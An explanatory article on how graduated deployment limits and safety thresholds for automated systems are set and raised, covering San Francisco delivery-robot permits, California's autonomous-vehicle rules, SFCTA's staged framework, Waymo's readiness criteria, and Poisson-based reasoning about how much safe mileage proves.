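# Graduated deployment limits for automated systems: how they are set, raised and removed, and who may change them

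## What are deployment limits and safety thresholds?

A deployment limit, or cap, restricts how much, where or with what powers an automated system may operate. It may be a maximum number of vehicles, a map of permitted streets, a top speed, or a list of actions that software may take without human approval. The limit is graduated if whoever sets it plans to raise it in steps as evidence of safety builds up. Regulators and companies have used graduated limits for systems such as driverless taxis, sidewalk delivery robots and AI models.

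A safety threshold is the value of a measured quantity at which a limit or safeguard must change. The quantity might be injuries per mile for a vehicle, or a score on a test of dangerous capabilities for an AI model. The developers of the most capable AI models publish policies, called frontier safety frameworks, that set out which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards.

Some laws define "deployment" more narrowly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving vehicles, defines it in *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* as operation on public roads outside a testing program. A deployment limit in the broader sense also covers tests, since a test car on a public road can hurt people too.

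### The cycle

A regulator or a company sets a limit, the system operates under it, and someone measures what happens. A decision-maker then expands the limit, keeps it or reduces it, and the process repeats. A period of operation under one fixed set of limits is called a stage, and the decision between two stages is called a gate. A full description of a gate includes what evidence it requires and who makes the decision. A return to an earlier, more restricted stage is called a demotion.

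California's rules for self-driving vehicles allow limits to be both relaxed and tightened. Manufacturers must test with a safety driver, then without one, before they apply to offer a commercial service. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lets the department reduce a company's daily fleet, operating area or hours, or require a test driver or support staff in the vehicle again. The company can then submit data on how it has fixed the problem, and the department must lift the restriction once it finds the data satisfactory.

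### An invented example: a delivery robot on two streets

Suppose a city lets a company run ten delivery robots on two streets for six months. Each robot covers ten miles a day, so the fleet travels 18,000 miles in 180 days. The city has announced in advance that the company may expand if its robots injure no more than one person per 10,000 miles, and must cut back if they injure more than three. If the rate falls between those thresholds, the company continues on the same terms for another six months. The head of the transport department applies the thresholds, and only the city council may change them.

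One injury in 18,000 miles is a rate of about 0.6 per 10,000 miles, so the department head can allow twenty robots on four streets. With three injuries, the rate is 1.7 and the fleet stays at ten. With six, the rate is 3.3 and the company reduces the fleet to five robots on one street.

A city can revise the limit, the threshold or the rule on who may change them without revising the other two.

The deployment limit is ten robots on two streets. When the department head raises it after six months of good results, the council's safety threshold does not change.

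Suppose the threshold for expansion is one injury per 10,000 miles and the council relaxes it to two. A company with a rate between one and two, which previously had to wait, may now expand. The change doesn't make any robot safer or immediately put more robots on the street.

Under the rule on authority, the council chooses the numbers and the department head applies them. If the council hands the department head's job to the company, the limit is still ten and the threshold is still one, but a business with an interest in expanding now judges whether its own record is good enough. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, a local planning agency, objects to something close to this in California. In its *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025), which proposes its own five stages, the agency complains that current rules leave much of the decision-making to operators,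 who "may not fully internalize the risks and broader costs" of poor performance.

San Francisco's limits on delivery robots are a real example. In 2017 a member of the city's Board of Supervisors proposed banning the robots, but the board settled on test permits instead. As of June 2025, Section 794 of the San Francisco Public Works Code allows up to three robots per permit and nine citywide. The robots may go no faster than three miles per hour, and a human operator must be within 30 feet. A permit lasts up to 180 days. The Public Works Director may extend it twice, by 90 days each time, after the company hands over its test data and describes any safety incidents.

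The director may also add conditions to a permit, modify it or suspend it, but cannot allow more than three robots per permit or nine citywide. The ordinance sets those limits, so raising them requires new legislation. The ordinance has no safety threshold. The director receives incident reports, but no injury rate or incident count determines whether a permit continues, and a good record does not entitle a company to more robots. A company can apply for a second permit if few others have applied in the first six months, but that condition depends on demand for permits, not on safety.

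### What a limit can restrict

Fleet size is the most visible kind of limit, but regulators usually combine several kinds. In November 2026, Miami-Dade County in Florida was considering limits on delivery robots' speed, idling and operating areas (Cabrera, 2026, *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County*). The examples below for number, area and speed come from San Francisco's delivery-robot code; the rest are illustrations.

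| What the limit restricts | Example |
|---|---|
| Number of units | No more than nine delivery robots in the city at any time |
| Area | Delivery robots only in certain industrial districts, and never on streets with a record of serious injuries |
| Hours | A driverless taxi service that runs in the evening but not at rush hour |
| Speed | A top speed of three miles per hour |
| Users | Employees may ride in a test car; the public may not |
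| Permissions | An AI assistant may draft an email, but a person must send it |
| Computing power | An AI agent may use 100 processor-hours on a task and must then stop |

These limits reduce risk in different ways. SFCTA reasons that a larger fleet makes an incident more likely, other things being equal, while a higher speed makes injuries worse in a crash. Restrictions on area, road type and weather keep a vehicle out of conditions that are harder to handle. For software, limiting permissions restricts what a mistake can affect.

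A single permit can require a company to get approval before changing some limits but not others. In California, a manufacturer with a deployment permit needs the California DMV's approval before it adds a type of road or a new area, changes its days or hours of operation, drops a restriction such as one on driving in fog, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. That provision does not require approval to add vehicles, although the department can order a company to run fewer after something goes wrong.

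### Operational design domain, safety case and exposure

For automated vehicles, engineers and regulators group many of these restrictions under the term operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the maker designed the vehicle to drive itself or a regulator permits it to. A standard example, from Standardland's *ODD*, is a vehicle that drives itself only within a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

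California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines the operational design domain as the conditions a vehicle is designed to operate in, and the permit makes that domain a legal limit. The manufacturer names the domain in its application and certifies that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside it, and the DMV may revoke the permit of a company that operates outside it. Under guidance from the University of York, the vehicle must drive safely while the conditions hold, detect when they no longer do, and then either hand control to a human driver or reach a "minimum risk condition", usually a safe stop. Under the same guidance, a manufacturer that cannot show the vehicle is safe enough within the conditions may need to narrow them, so a tighter limit can make up for weaker evidence.

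A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) set out the structure of such an argument in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. The main claim, that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, rests on two narrower claims, one about operation inside the defined conditions and one about times when the system is outside them. Engineers support the first of these narrower claims by identifying the hazardous situations that could arise and arguing that the design deals with each, down to the level of particular components and tests.

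Hawkins and colleagues take the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, so someone must choose a standard before engineers can use a safety case to argue that a system meets it. Their method also covers only the work that engineers do before a system enters service. A safety case for ten robots on two streets does not automatically cover twenty robots on four, so California asks for an updated safety case when a manufacturer applies to operate under wider conditions.

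Exposure is the amount of operation in which harm could occur. Miles are the usual unit for vehicles, but hours, users or actions may suit software better. A threshold such as injuries per mile is a count of harm divided by exposure, so checking it requires both numbers. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) found in 2025 that California did not publish even the total autonomous miles each company drove in a given city, so outsiders could count crashes but not calculate a crash rate.

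Total harm can also grow while the rate stays the same. If the invented company doubles its fleet to twenty and the injury rate doesn't change, its robots will travel 36,000 miles in the next six months and injure two people instead of one. Its result against the threshold will be the same as before. A city that wants to limit total harm has to limit exposure as well as the rate.

### How a staged limit differs from other restrictions

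A one-off approval covers a single request, while a staged system also sets out from the start what the operator must show to reach the next stage. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that most commercial drones in the United States may not fly beyond the pilot's line of sight unless the operator obtains an individual waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration. Such a waiver can carry strict conditions, but by itself it does not set out what the operator would have to show to do more.

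A ban sets no condition that an operator can meet to have it lifted. Until April 2026, California prohibited self-driving vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more on its roads. A company could not qualify to run a heavy truck, however many safe miles it had logged in smaller cars, until the state replaced the ban with staged permits.

A staged limit is hardest to distinguish from a commercial rollout slowed by short supply. A company that can build only ten robots a month, and opens one street after another as they arrive, looks from the outside as if it is expanding cautiously. If a hundred more robots arrived tomorrow, a company under a staged limit would store them until the next gate, while one limited only by supply would send them out on deliveries regardless of the injury record.

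A limit binds when it stops the operator from doing something it otherwise could and would do. A ceiling of a thousand robots does not bind a company that owns forty and has no plans for more. Adjusting a limit means changing its value while the constraint, its purpose and the means of enforcing it remain. Removing a limit means ending the constraint. A city can do this openly, by repealing the limit, or in effect, for instance by setting the number so high that no operator will ever reach it.

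### Evidence that only operation can supply

Simulation, closed tracks and safety drivers can reveal a great deal about a system before it works on its own among the public, but they cannot reproduce everything it will meet there. The first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which the UN's forum on vehicle standards approved in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), do not rest mainly on a driving test. Japan's representative explained in March, according to a meeting record published by GlobalAutoRegs, that the drafts relied more on the safety case, monitoring in service and the company's system for managing safety than on strict pass/fail criteria. The international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but added, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), that "the true test of these systems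 will come from operational experience."

Some of the evidence needed to justify letting a system operate can come only from operating it, which exposes people to a risk that nobody has yet measured.

A limit caps the harm a mistake can do, although it does not remove the difficulty. The expected number of injuries is the true injury rate multiplied by the exposure. The city can choose the exposure before the first stage, even though it does not yet know the rate. If the hypothetical robots are ten times more dangerous than the threshold allows and nobody stops them sooner, ten of them would injure about 18 people in six months, and a hundred would injure about 180.

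Limiting the miles a robot travels reduces the risk to the public, but it also reduces the evidence about whether the robot is safe. A single robot would cover only 1,800 miles in six months. Even if it were three times more dangerous than the threshold allows, it would more likely than not hurt no one in that time, and the city would learn very little. SFCTA distinguishes "risk management", which limits the public's exposure to danger, from "proof-of-safety", which demonstrates safety with statistical rigor. The agency designed its proposal mainly for risk management, which a small first stage can do well even though it falls far short of proving safety.

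## How is the first limit set?

A city can work out a first limit from the amount of harm it is willing to risk. The expected number of injuries in a year is the product of three quantities:

expected injuries = injury rate per mile × miles per vehicle × number of vehicles

Once the city decides how many expected injuries it will accept, which is its harm budget, it can solve for the size of the fleet:

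maximum vehicles = harm budget ÷ (injury rate per mile × miles per vehicle)

Suppose a company wants to start a driverless taxi service, and its injury rate could be as high as 225 injuries per 100 million miles. That is three times the US average for human driving, which SFCTA puts at 75. At that rate, a taxi that drives 50,000 miles a year would cause an expected 0.1125 injuries a year, or about one every nine years. If the city accepts at most two expected injuries a year, it can allow 17 taxis (2 ÷ 0.1125 = 17.8, rounded down).

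If the city knew that the taxis were as safe as human drivers, the same budget would allow 53 of them. If each taxi drove 100,000 miles a year, it would allow only eight. Because the company decides how far each taxi drives, a limit on the fleet's total mileage, here about 890,000 miles a year, controls harm more directly than a limit on the number of taxis.

The budget limits the average number of injuries per year, so a bad year can exceed it. If injuries happen independently, 17 taxis at the pessimistic rate have a 30% chance of injuring three or more people in a year. A city that wanted to be 95% sure of no more than two injuries could deploy at most seven taxis.

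### Evidence and value judgements

Mileage per vehicle is a fact the city can check against the company's records. The injury rate is also a fact, but nobody knows it before the first stage. Simulation and tests with a safety driver narrow the range of plausible rates, and someone then has to choose a figure within it. Using 225 when the best estimate might be 75 is a judgment about how cautious to be.

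The harm budget is a value judgement, because no test can show that two injuries a year are acceptable and three are not. The city also has to decide whether a bruise counts the same as a broken spine, and whether to subtract the injuries that human drivers would have caused. Over the 850,000 miles that 17 taxis cover in a year, average human drivers would injure about 0.6 people. If every taxi trip replaces a trip in an ordinary car, the service adds about 1.3 expected injuries rather than 1.9.

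### San Francisco's proposed stages

SFCTA developed its 2025 proposal with a panel of experts in automation and road safety, and did not base it on an explicit harm budget. The proposal has five stages, each with its own set of limits.

| | Testing with a driver | Driverless pilot | Commercial 1 | Commercial 2 | Commercial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per 250,000 residents | 100 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
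| Hours | All | Evening | Evening | Midday and evening | All |
| Area | Few or no limits | Mainly low-density residential | Mainly low-density residential | Everywhere but the urban core | Few or no limits |
| Top speed (mph) | 65 | 25 | 25 | 35 | 65 |
| Freeways | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Weather | All | Fair, up to minor rain or fog | Fair, up to minor rain or fog | Fair, up to minor rain or fog | All |
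| Public passengers | No | Yes, without fares | Paying | Paying | Paying |

The limits are loose while a safety driver is behind the wheel and much tighter once the cars run without one. The permitted fleet halves, the top speed drops from 65 to 25 miles per hour, and the cars may operate only in the evening.

For San Francisco, the pilot limit comes to 170 vehicles, ten times the 17 in the taxi example. In the agency's simulation, however, the fleet covered only 1.3 million driverless miles in its pilot year, fewer than 10,000 per vehicle. Even at 225 injuries per 100 million miles, it would cause about three injuries. At the same rate, 170 vehicles driven 50,000 miles each would cause about 19, and the proposal does not cap mileage.

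To move up, a company must complete a minimum mileage and keep its rates of various events below set standards.

| Standard (events per 100 million miles) | To enter the pilot | To enter Commercial 1 | To enter Commercial 2 | To enter Commercial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum miles completed (with a safety driver before the pilot, without one after that) | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
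| Collisions with property damage only | 132 | 132 | 132 | 132 |
| Injuries | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Deaths | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Obstructions of first responders | 7,000 | 3,000 | 400 | 200 |
| Unplanned stops over 2 minutes | 500,000 | 167,000 | 25,000 | 12,500 |
| Unplanned stops over 15 minutes | 50,000 | 17,000 | 2,500 | 1,300 |
| Vehicles that staff must retrieve | 7,000 | 3,000 | 400 | 200 |

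Another standard covers disengagements, when the automation gives up control or the safety driver takes over, but it applies only to testing with a driver.

The crash standards stay the same as the fleet grows because the agency holds that it is never acceptable for the cars to be less safe than human drivers. The other standards tighten. A stalled car may hurt no one, but stalls are common enough to give early warning of trouble. Deaths are so rare that a small fleet will probably record none, even if it is unsafe.

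SFCTA calls its crash standards placeholders. They are national averages for human drivers in 2022, with alcohol-impaired drivers left out of the death rate. The agency acknowledges that a national average may be the wrong comparison for a particular city, and that people underreport their own collisions. It suggests that a final version use local rates, and perhaps only the records of alert and attentive drivers. It describes the scheme as a way to manage risk, although the data the scheme would collect could eventually help to prove safety.

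To show how the stages would work, the agency simulated a company called Omicron. Omicron tested with safety drivers for 22 months before starting its driverless pilot. A month into the pilot, one of its cars had a collision that damaged property but injured nobody. Omicron had driven only 309,000 driverless miles by the end of that quarter, so one collision gave it a rate of 324 per 100 million miles, far above the standard of 132. The simulated regulator put the company on provisional status and required its rate to fall each quarter. The rate fell below the standard after a few more months without a collision, and Omicron went on to carry paying passengers.

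Omicron's cars stopped in traffic too often, which caused its longest delay. Crashes played no part in it. Omicron could have entered the final stage in October 2025 but had to wait until April 2027.

The simulation shows that a regulator could operate the scheme, but it is no evidence that the standards are right. The agency based Omicron's crash rates on the same national figures for human drivers that it used for the standards, so it is unsurprising that the company eventually met them. The agency would leave the final decision to the regulator. If another driver caused a serious crash that no reasonable person could have avoided, the regulator might put the company on provisional status. If the company had been negligent, the regulator might restrict or revoke its permit. Either way, the regulator would have to justify its decision in writing.

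### What counts as human-level safety

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) found that a UN regulation on automated driving and a 2022 EU regulation also use the performance of human drivers as the baseline for acceptable risk. Of the two, only the EU regulation ties the comparison to the conditions in which the vehicle operates.

Those conditions can change the answer a great deal. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest. They give the example of a new automated car with modern safety equipment, driving on empty city streets in good weather. The average human-driven car is 12 years old, has worse equipment, and is also driven in snow and on dangerous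 back roads. The new car could have the better record even if its software drives worse than a person would in the same car on the same streets.

A regulator also has to choose how much safer than a human driver the vehicle must be. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study that found people might tolerate automated cars that were four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement.

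### California's mileage minimums and safety case

California's rules of April 2026 require much less mileage than the San Francisco proposal. A light vehicle must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver, while SFCTA would require 2 million. One taxi in the earlier example drives 50,000 miles in a year. California requires another 50,000 miles without a driver before commercial service, while SFCTA would require a million before a company could charge fares.

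The draft testing rules that California DMV (2026) published in January require the company to first test its vehicles under controlled conditions that resemble the intended operational design domain. It must then spread its 50,000 test miles across that domain. Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles. For heavy trucks, up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles in each phase may come from comparable conditions in other states. A company that already has a driverless testing permit and wants to change its terms, for instance to add a new area, needs another 25,000 miles with a safety driver, or 250,000 for a heavy truck.

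These minimums determine when a company may start, but they do not cap its fleet. Under the draft, the fee for a safety-driver permit covers ten vehicles, and the company can add more for $50 per batch of up to ten. The first limit therefore mostly restricts operating conditions, which the company proposes and the department approves.

Driving 50,000 miles will expose a system that fails every few hundred miles, but the distance is too short to reveal much about injuries, so the department has to rely heavily on the safety case for that. According to the law firm Covington, the safety case must cover at least 14 areas, including testing, maintenance, cybersecurity, remote assistance and incident response, and the department may bring in outside experts to review it.

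The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department did not prescribe a single safety standard because none exists for automated driving. Manufacturers must instead state which standards and methods they used and describe how their evidence supports the safety case, but they do not have to submit all of that evidence. The department also stopped collecting disengagement reports, which it considered uninformative because they mixed real failures with routine and precautionary takeovers. It now asks for reports of failures that prevent the system from driving reliably. SFCTA, by contrast, kept disengagements as one of its standards.

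The department must be satisfied that a vehicle does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of death or injury before it grants a deployment permit. Covington notes that the regulations do not define the phrase. A company can therefore know exactly how many miles it must drive without knowing how safe its vehicles must be. This discretion lets the department respond to a weak safety case that meets every formal requirement, but outsiders have no number to check its decision against.

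### Waymo's twelve readiness criteria

Companies also set their own limits. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, decides internally whether a new version of its driving system is ready and how widely to use it. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, describes the company's twelve criteria.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
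|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes a test for each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to dangerous situations that other road users create, compared with a model human driver |
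| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded vehicles |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behavior near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Performance in scenarios likely to cause serious injury |
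| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", each with a deadline for resolution |
| Field safety | Monitoring in service, with the option to suspend operations |

The model human driver in the collision tests is sober and watching the road. That is a more demanding comparison than the average driver, on which SFCTA's placeholder injury rate is based.

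The specialists responsible for each method report to a steering committee of senior leaders, which recommends a decision to Waymo's Safety Board. The board approves the targets before the evaluation and the release after it. It also sets the maximum mileage for the fleet, divides that mileage among cities and decides how gradually to introduce the new software. Favarò and colleagues explain the mileage limit in the same terms as the harm budget, saying that limiting exposure limits the remaining risk. If the board is less sure how the system will cope with one city's weather, it can allow fewer miles there.

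The paper gives none of the targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure and then on minimum values. The company weighs the twelve results together without a formula, and a single failed indicator seldom decides the outcome, although individual events have blocked releases in the past. This allows expert judgement about risks that are hard to quantify, but an outsider cannot calculate what mileage limit the criteria would produce or tell whether the board has become more lenient. Waymo acknowledges in *Safe to Deploy* that the industry has no consensus on how a company should show that it is ready.

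### Deploying before the evidence is complete

Some evidence can come only from operation, so a company has to decide whether to launch before it has conclusive proof of safety. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) proposes conditions for launching responsibly without that proof.

They illustrate the problem with a very large test program: 10 million miles of road tests, 100 million miles of recorded driving data and 10 billion miles of simulation based on that data. Even this would miss many rare hazards. Suppose there are 50 hazards, each of which a car meets once per 100 million miles on average. After 100 million miles of data collection, about 18 of them will not have appeared. Together, those 18 will turn up about once every 5.4 million miles, and the engineers will have had no chance to prepare for them.

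The approach called a positive trust balance separates how safe a self-driving car is expected to be from how confident the company is in that expectation. At launch, the company's best estimate must already be that the car is acceptably safe, for example at least as safe as a human driver. The company may be less certain of that estimate than traditional safety engineering would demand, as long as it has a strong system for learning from operation and correcting problems.

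Under this approach, the company does as much analysis, simulation and testing as is feasible. It follows established engineering standards, because good test results are less convincing if the process behind them was careless. After launch, it tracks near misses and other warning signs and fixes their causes without waiting for a series of fatal crashes. It also needs a safety culture strong enough to keep these commitments when they become expensive.

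Koopman and Wagner warn companies not to set low initial standards on the theory that later updates will fix the bugs. A small pilot should meet the same standard of expected safety as a large launch. In the taxi example, a best estimate of 75 injuries per 100 million miles might justify starting the service, and the possibility that the rate is 225 is a reason to start with only 17 taxis. If the best estimate were 225, a company following this approach would not launch, even though 17 taxis would fit within the harm budget.

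The approach's weakness is that it depends on promises about future conduct. A regulator can inspect test results when it grants a permit, but it can't yet see whether the company will investigate near misses two years later. A cap helps because the company has to come back for permission to grow, and by then it will have a record of how it handled the first problems.

### The cost of a tight limit

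Human drivers killed more than 37,000 people on US roads in 2016. If automated vehicles are safer than human drivers, each month of delay in deploying them means more deaths. In a 2017 report, *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND tried to estimate how many. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarizes their results.

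*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report, modeled 500 possible futures, varying factors such as how quickly people adopt automated cars and how quickly the cars improve. In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020 and improve to 90% safer by 2035. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In another, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect, so sales start in 2040 and the cars have saved 580,000 lives by 2070. Earlier introduction saved more lives in the long term in all 500 futures, and in the near term in most of them. One reason is that the researchers expected cars to improve faster as they gained experience on the road.

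Kalra said the right moment to allow the cars is probably when they are somewhere between slightly better than human drivers and nearly perfect, because a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths. The researchers did not conclude that regulators should allow the cars as soon as they beat the average driver. RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017), an online tool based on the model, describes the forces behind such projections as "deeply uncertain". RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and said this had not influenced the work.

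Koopman and Wagner observed that the model assumes everyone knows how safe the cars are when they go on sale, but a regulator setting a first limit does not know this. Koopman and Widen add that the regulator will not find out quickly, because US drivers travel about 74 million miles per death, and robotaxi companies were claiming one to three million miles each when Koopman and Widen wrote. Larger operators have since built up far more experience, though a new operator still starts with none. Driverless cars made 400,731 trips in San Francisco in December 2024 alone, according to state data that SFCTA cites.

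Koopman and Widen also object to who bears the risk. If a city accepts more danger now so that the cars will improve faster, today's pedestrians, most of whom never agreed to it, face that danger for the benefit of future road users. The distribution of risk may matter even if the cars already reduce total deaths. Koopman and Widen quote another researcher's example of a car that saves 1,000 occupants but kills 100 additional pedestrians, which the public might reject despite the net saving of 900 lives.

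Their other concern is that automated cars can fail together, and a cap limits how many can do so at once. A defective software update can affect every car in a fleet, as can a power cut that disables traffic signals, whereas human drivers do not all develop the same fault overnight. Injuries would then come in clusters, and the calculation that gave 17 taxis a 30% chance of three or more injuries would no longer hold, because it treats each injury as independent.

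RAND's comparison also involves a 20-year delay, while a first stage might last a year. Suppose a city holds the taxi fleet at 17 for one year when the company could have run 1,000. The missing taxis would have driven about 49 million miles, and human drivers would injure about 37 people over that distance. If the taxis are 10% safer than human drivers, the cap leads to roughly four additional injuries. If they are three times as dangerous and nobody intervenes, the cap prevents about 74. If those are the only two possibilities, the cap reduces expected injuries when the chance that the taxis are dangerous is above about 5%.

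If the safe version is 90% safer than human drivers, the cap allows 33 injuries that the larger fleet would have prevented, and the break-even chance rises to about 31%. Close monitoring raises it further, because the city could stop a dangerous fleet of 1,000 well before the end of the year. Faster learning from a larger fleet, which RAND emphasizes, also strengthens the case for a higher cap. A limit that made sense when the taxis were unproven becomes harder to defend with each month of good results, so the number of injuries the cap fails to prevent depends as much on how soon the city reviews it as on its initial size.

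## How much does a stage of safe operation prove?

Suppose the 17 taxis from the earlier example drive 850,000 miles in their first year without injuring anyone, and the company asks the city for a larger fleet. A very safe fleet could have produced that record, but so could a fairly dangerous one that got lucky. Before the city raises the limit, it needs to know how likely a fairly dangerous fleet would be to drive that far without injuring anyone.

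### The Poisson model and the rule of three

The Poisson model answers this for events that happen independently of each other and at a constant average rate. The probability of exactly k events is

e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

where m is the expected number of events, which is the rate multiplied by the exposure. For no events at all, the formula reduces to e^(−m). If the taxis are as safe as the average human driver, with 75 injuries per 100 million miles, m is 0.64 and they have a 53% chance of a year without injuries. If they are three times as dangerous, m is 1.9 and the chance is still 15%.

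The model also gives an upper bound on the rate. By convention, statisticians reject a rate if it would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, which happens when m exceeds the natural logarithm of 20, or 2.996. Rounding this to 3 gives the rule of three, which says that after N miles with no events, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/N. For the taxis, the bound is 3 ÷ 850,000, or 353 injuries per 100 million miles. This is higher than the rate of 225 that made the city cautious, so a clean year cannot rule that rate out.

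The bound means that a fleet with a higher true rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the city had reason to believe about the fleet's safety beforehand.

Each event in the record raises the bound. It is about 4.7/N after one event, 6.3/N after two and 7.8/N after three.

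### Why deaths take hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to deaths. In 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse than human drivers, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing the same for injuries would take 3.9 million miles without an injury.

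These distances are minimums because they assume a perfect record. One death would raise the 275 million miles to about 435 million. The distance also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components, and at that level 64 million miles would be enough.

Proving that the cars are safer than human drivers takes more miles when the difference is small. If they cause 20% fewer deaths per mile, a company would need to drive them 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that they are safer at 95% confidence. If they cause 5% fewer, it would need 215 billion miles. If they cause 80% fewer, the company would have an 87% chance of showing that they are safer within about 580 million miles, according to the Poisson model.

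### What Waymo's record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up from just over 220 million at the end of March (Waymo, 2026). The June total is nearly RAND's 275 million miles. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in an earlier update, the fleet would take about 16 months to drive that distance.

Waymo compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, about 3 instead of 58. Chance alone cannot explain that gap, even with so few crashes, because the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 85% to 99%. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, about 183 instead of 1,024.

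The results for individual cities are less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in three of its five areas, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many crashes human drivers would have had.

| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0 | 0.004% |
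| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 15% |

In Atlanta, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a record this good about one time in seven.

Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would kill about three people over 271 million miles, so even zero deaths over that distance would barely be enough to support a conclusion. Waymo instead cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

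The comparison has other limits. Waymo adjusts the human figures for where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. It pools results from many software versions, so the average may not describe the version now on the road. Analysts cautioned that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo did the analysis itself, although it publishes the data and has published the method in peer-reviewed journals.

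### How well real gates separate safe fleets from dangerous ones

A new operator has no such record, and regulators require much shorter distances. California requires 50,000 miles in each testing phase. A system with ten times SFCTA's placeholder injury rate for human drivers would cause an average of 0.375 injuries over that distance, so it would finish without an injury about 69% of the time. A system that matched the placeholder rate would do so 96% of the time. If a regulator initially thought the two equally likely, a clean record would raise the probability of the safer one to only 58%. In the first phase, a safety driver also prevents some of the injuries the automation would otherwise cause, so the record is even weaker evidence about the automation alone.

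SFCTA's own gates cover more miles. To stay below 75 injuries per 100 million miles, a company must have no injuries by the 1-million-mile gate, at most one by 2 million and at most three by 5 million. The Poisson model gives the chance that a fleet meets this standard at a single gate.

| True injury rate | At 1 million miles | At 2 million miles | At 5 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the standard | 69% | 83% | 88% |
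| Equal to the standard | 47% | 56% | 48% |
| Twice the standard | 22% | 20% | 6% |
| Five times the standard | 2% | 0.5% | Almost 0% |

All three gates would stop nearly every fleet with five times the permitted injury rate. The 1-million-mile gate is less reliable for fleets closer to the limit. It would pass more than a fifth of fleets with twice the permitted rate and reject nearly a third of those with half the permitted rate.

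The gates can hardly test whether a fleet meets the standard for deaths, because a fleet that killed people at ten times the permitted rate would have a 51% chance of reaching 5 million miles without a death.

A short record can also make a fleet look worse than it is. Omicron, the invented company in SFCTA's simulation, failed the standard for property-damage collisions after one such collision in 308,638 miles. A fleet exactly at that standard would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one such collision over that distance. A company that has driven less than about 758,000 miles will fail the standard after a single collision.

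Omicron could meet the regulator's demand for a falling rate without improving anything. By the end of the pilot it had driven 1.3 million miles with no further collisions, so its one collision now gave a rate of 77 per 100 million miles. A regulator could instead wait to apply the standard until a company has driven enough miles to have one collision and still meet it.

### Confidence bootstrapping

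The Poisson bound uses only the operating record and leaves out everything engineers learned before launch. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) combine the record with that earlier knowledge. They also estimate how likely the next stage is to pass without an accident, which is more practical than estimating the accident rate. They call the approach confidence bootstrapping because some initial confidence justifies a small amount of operation, and accident-free operation then builds the confidence to justify more.

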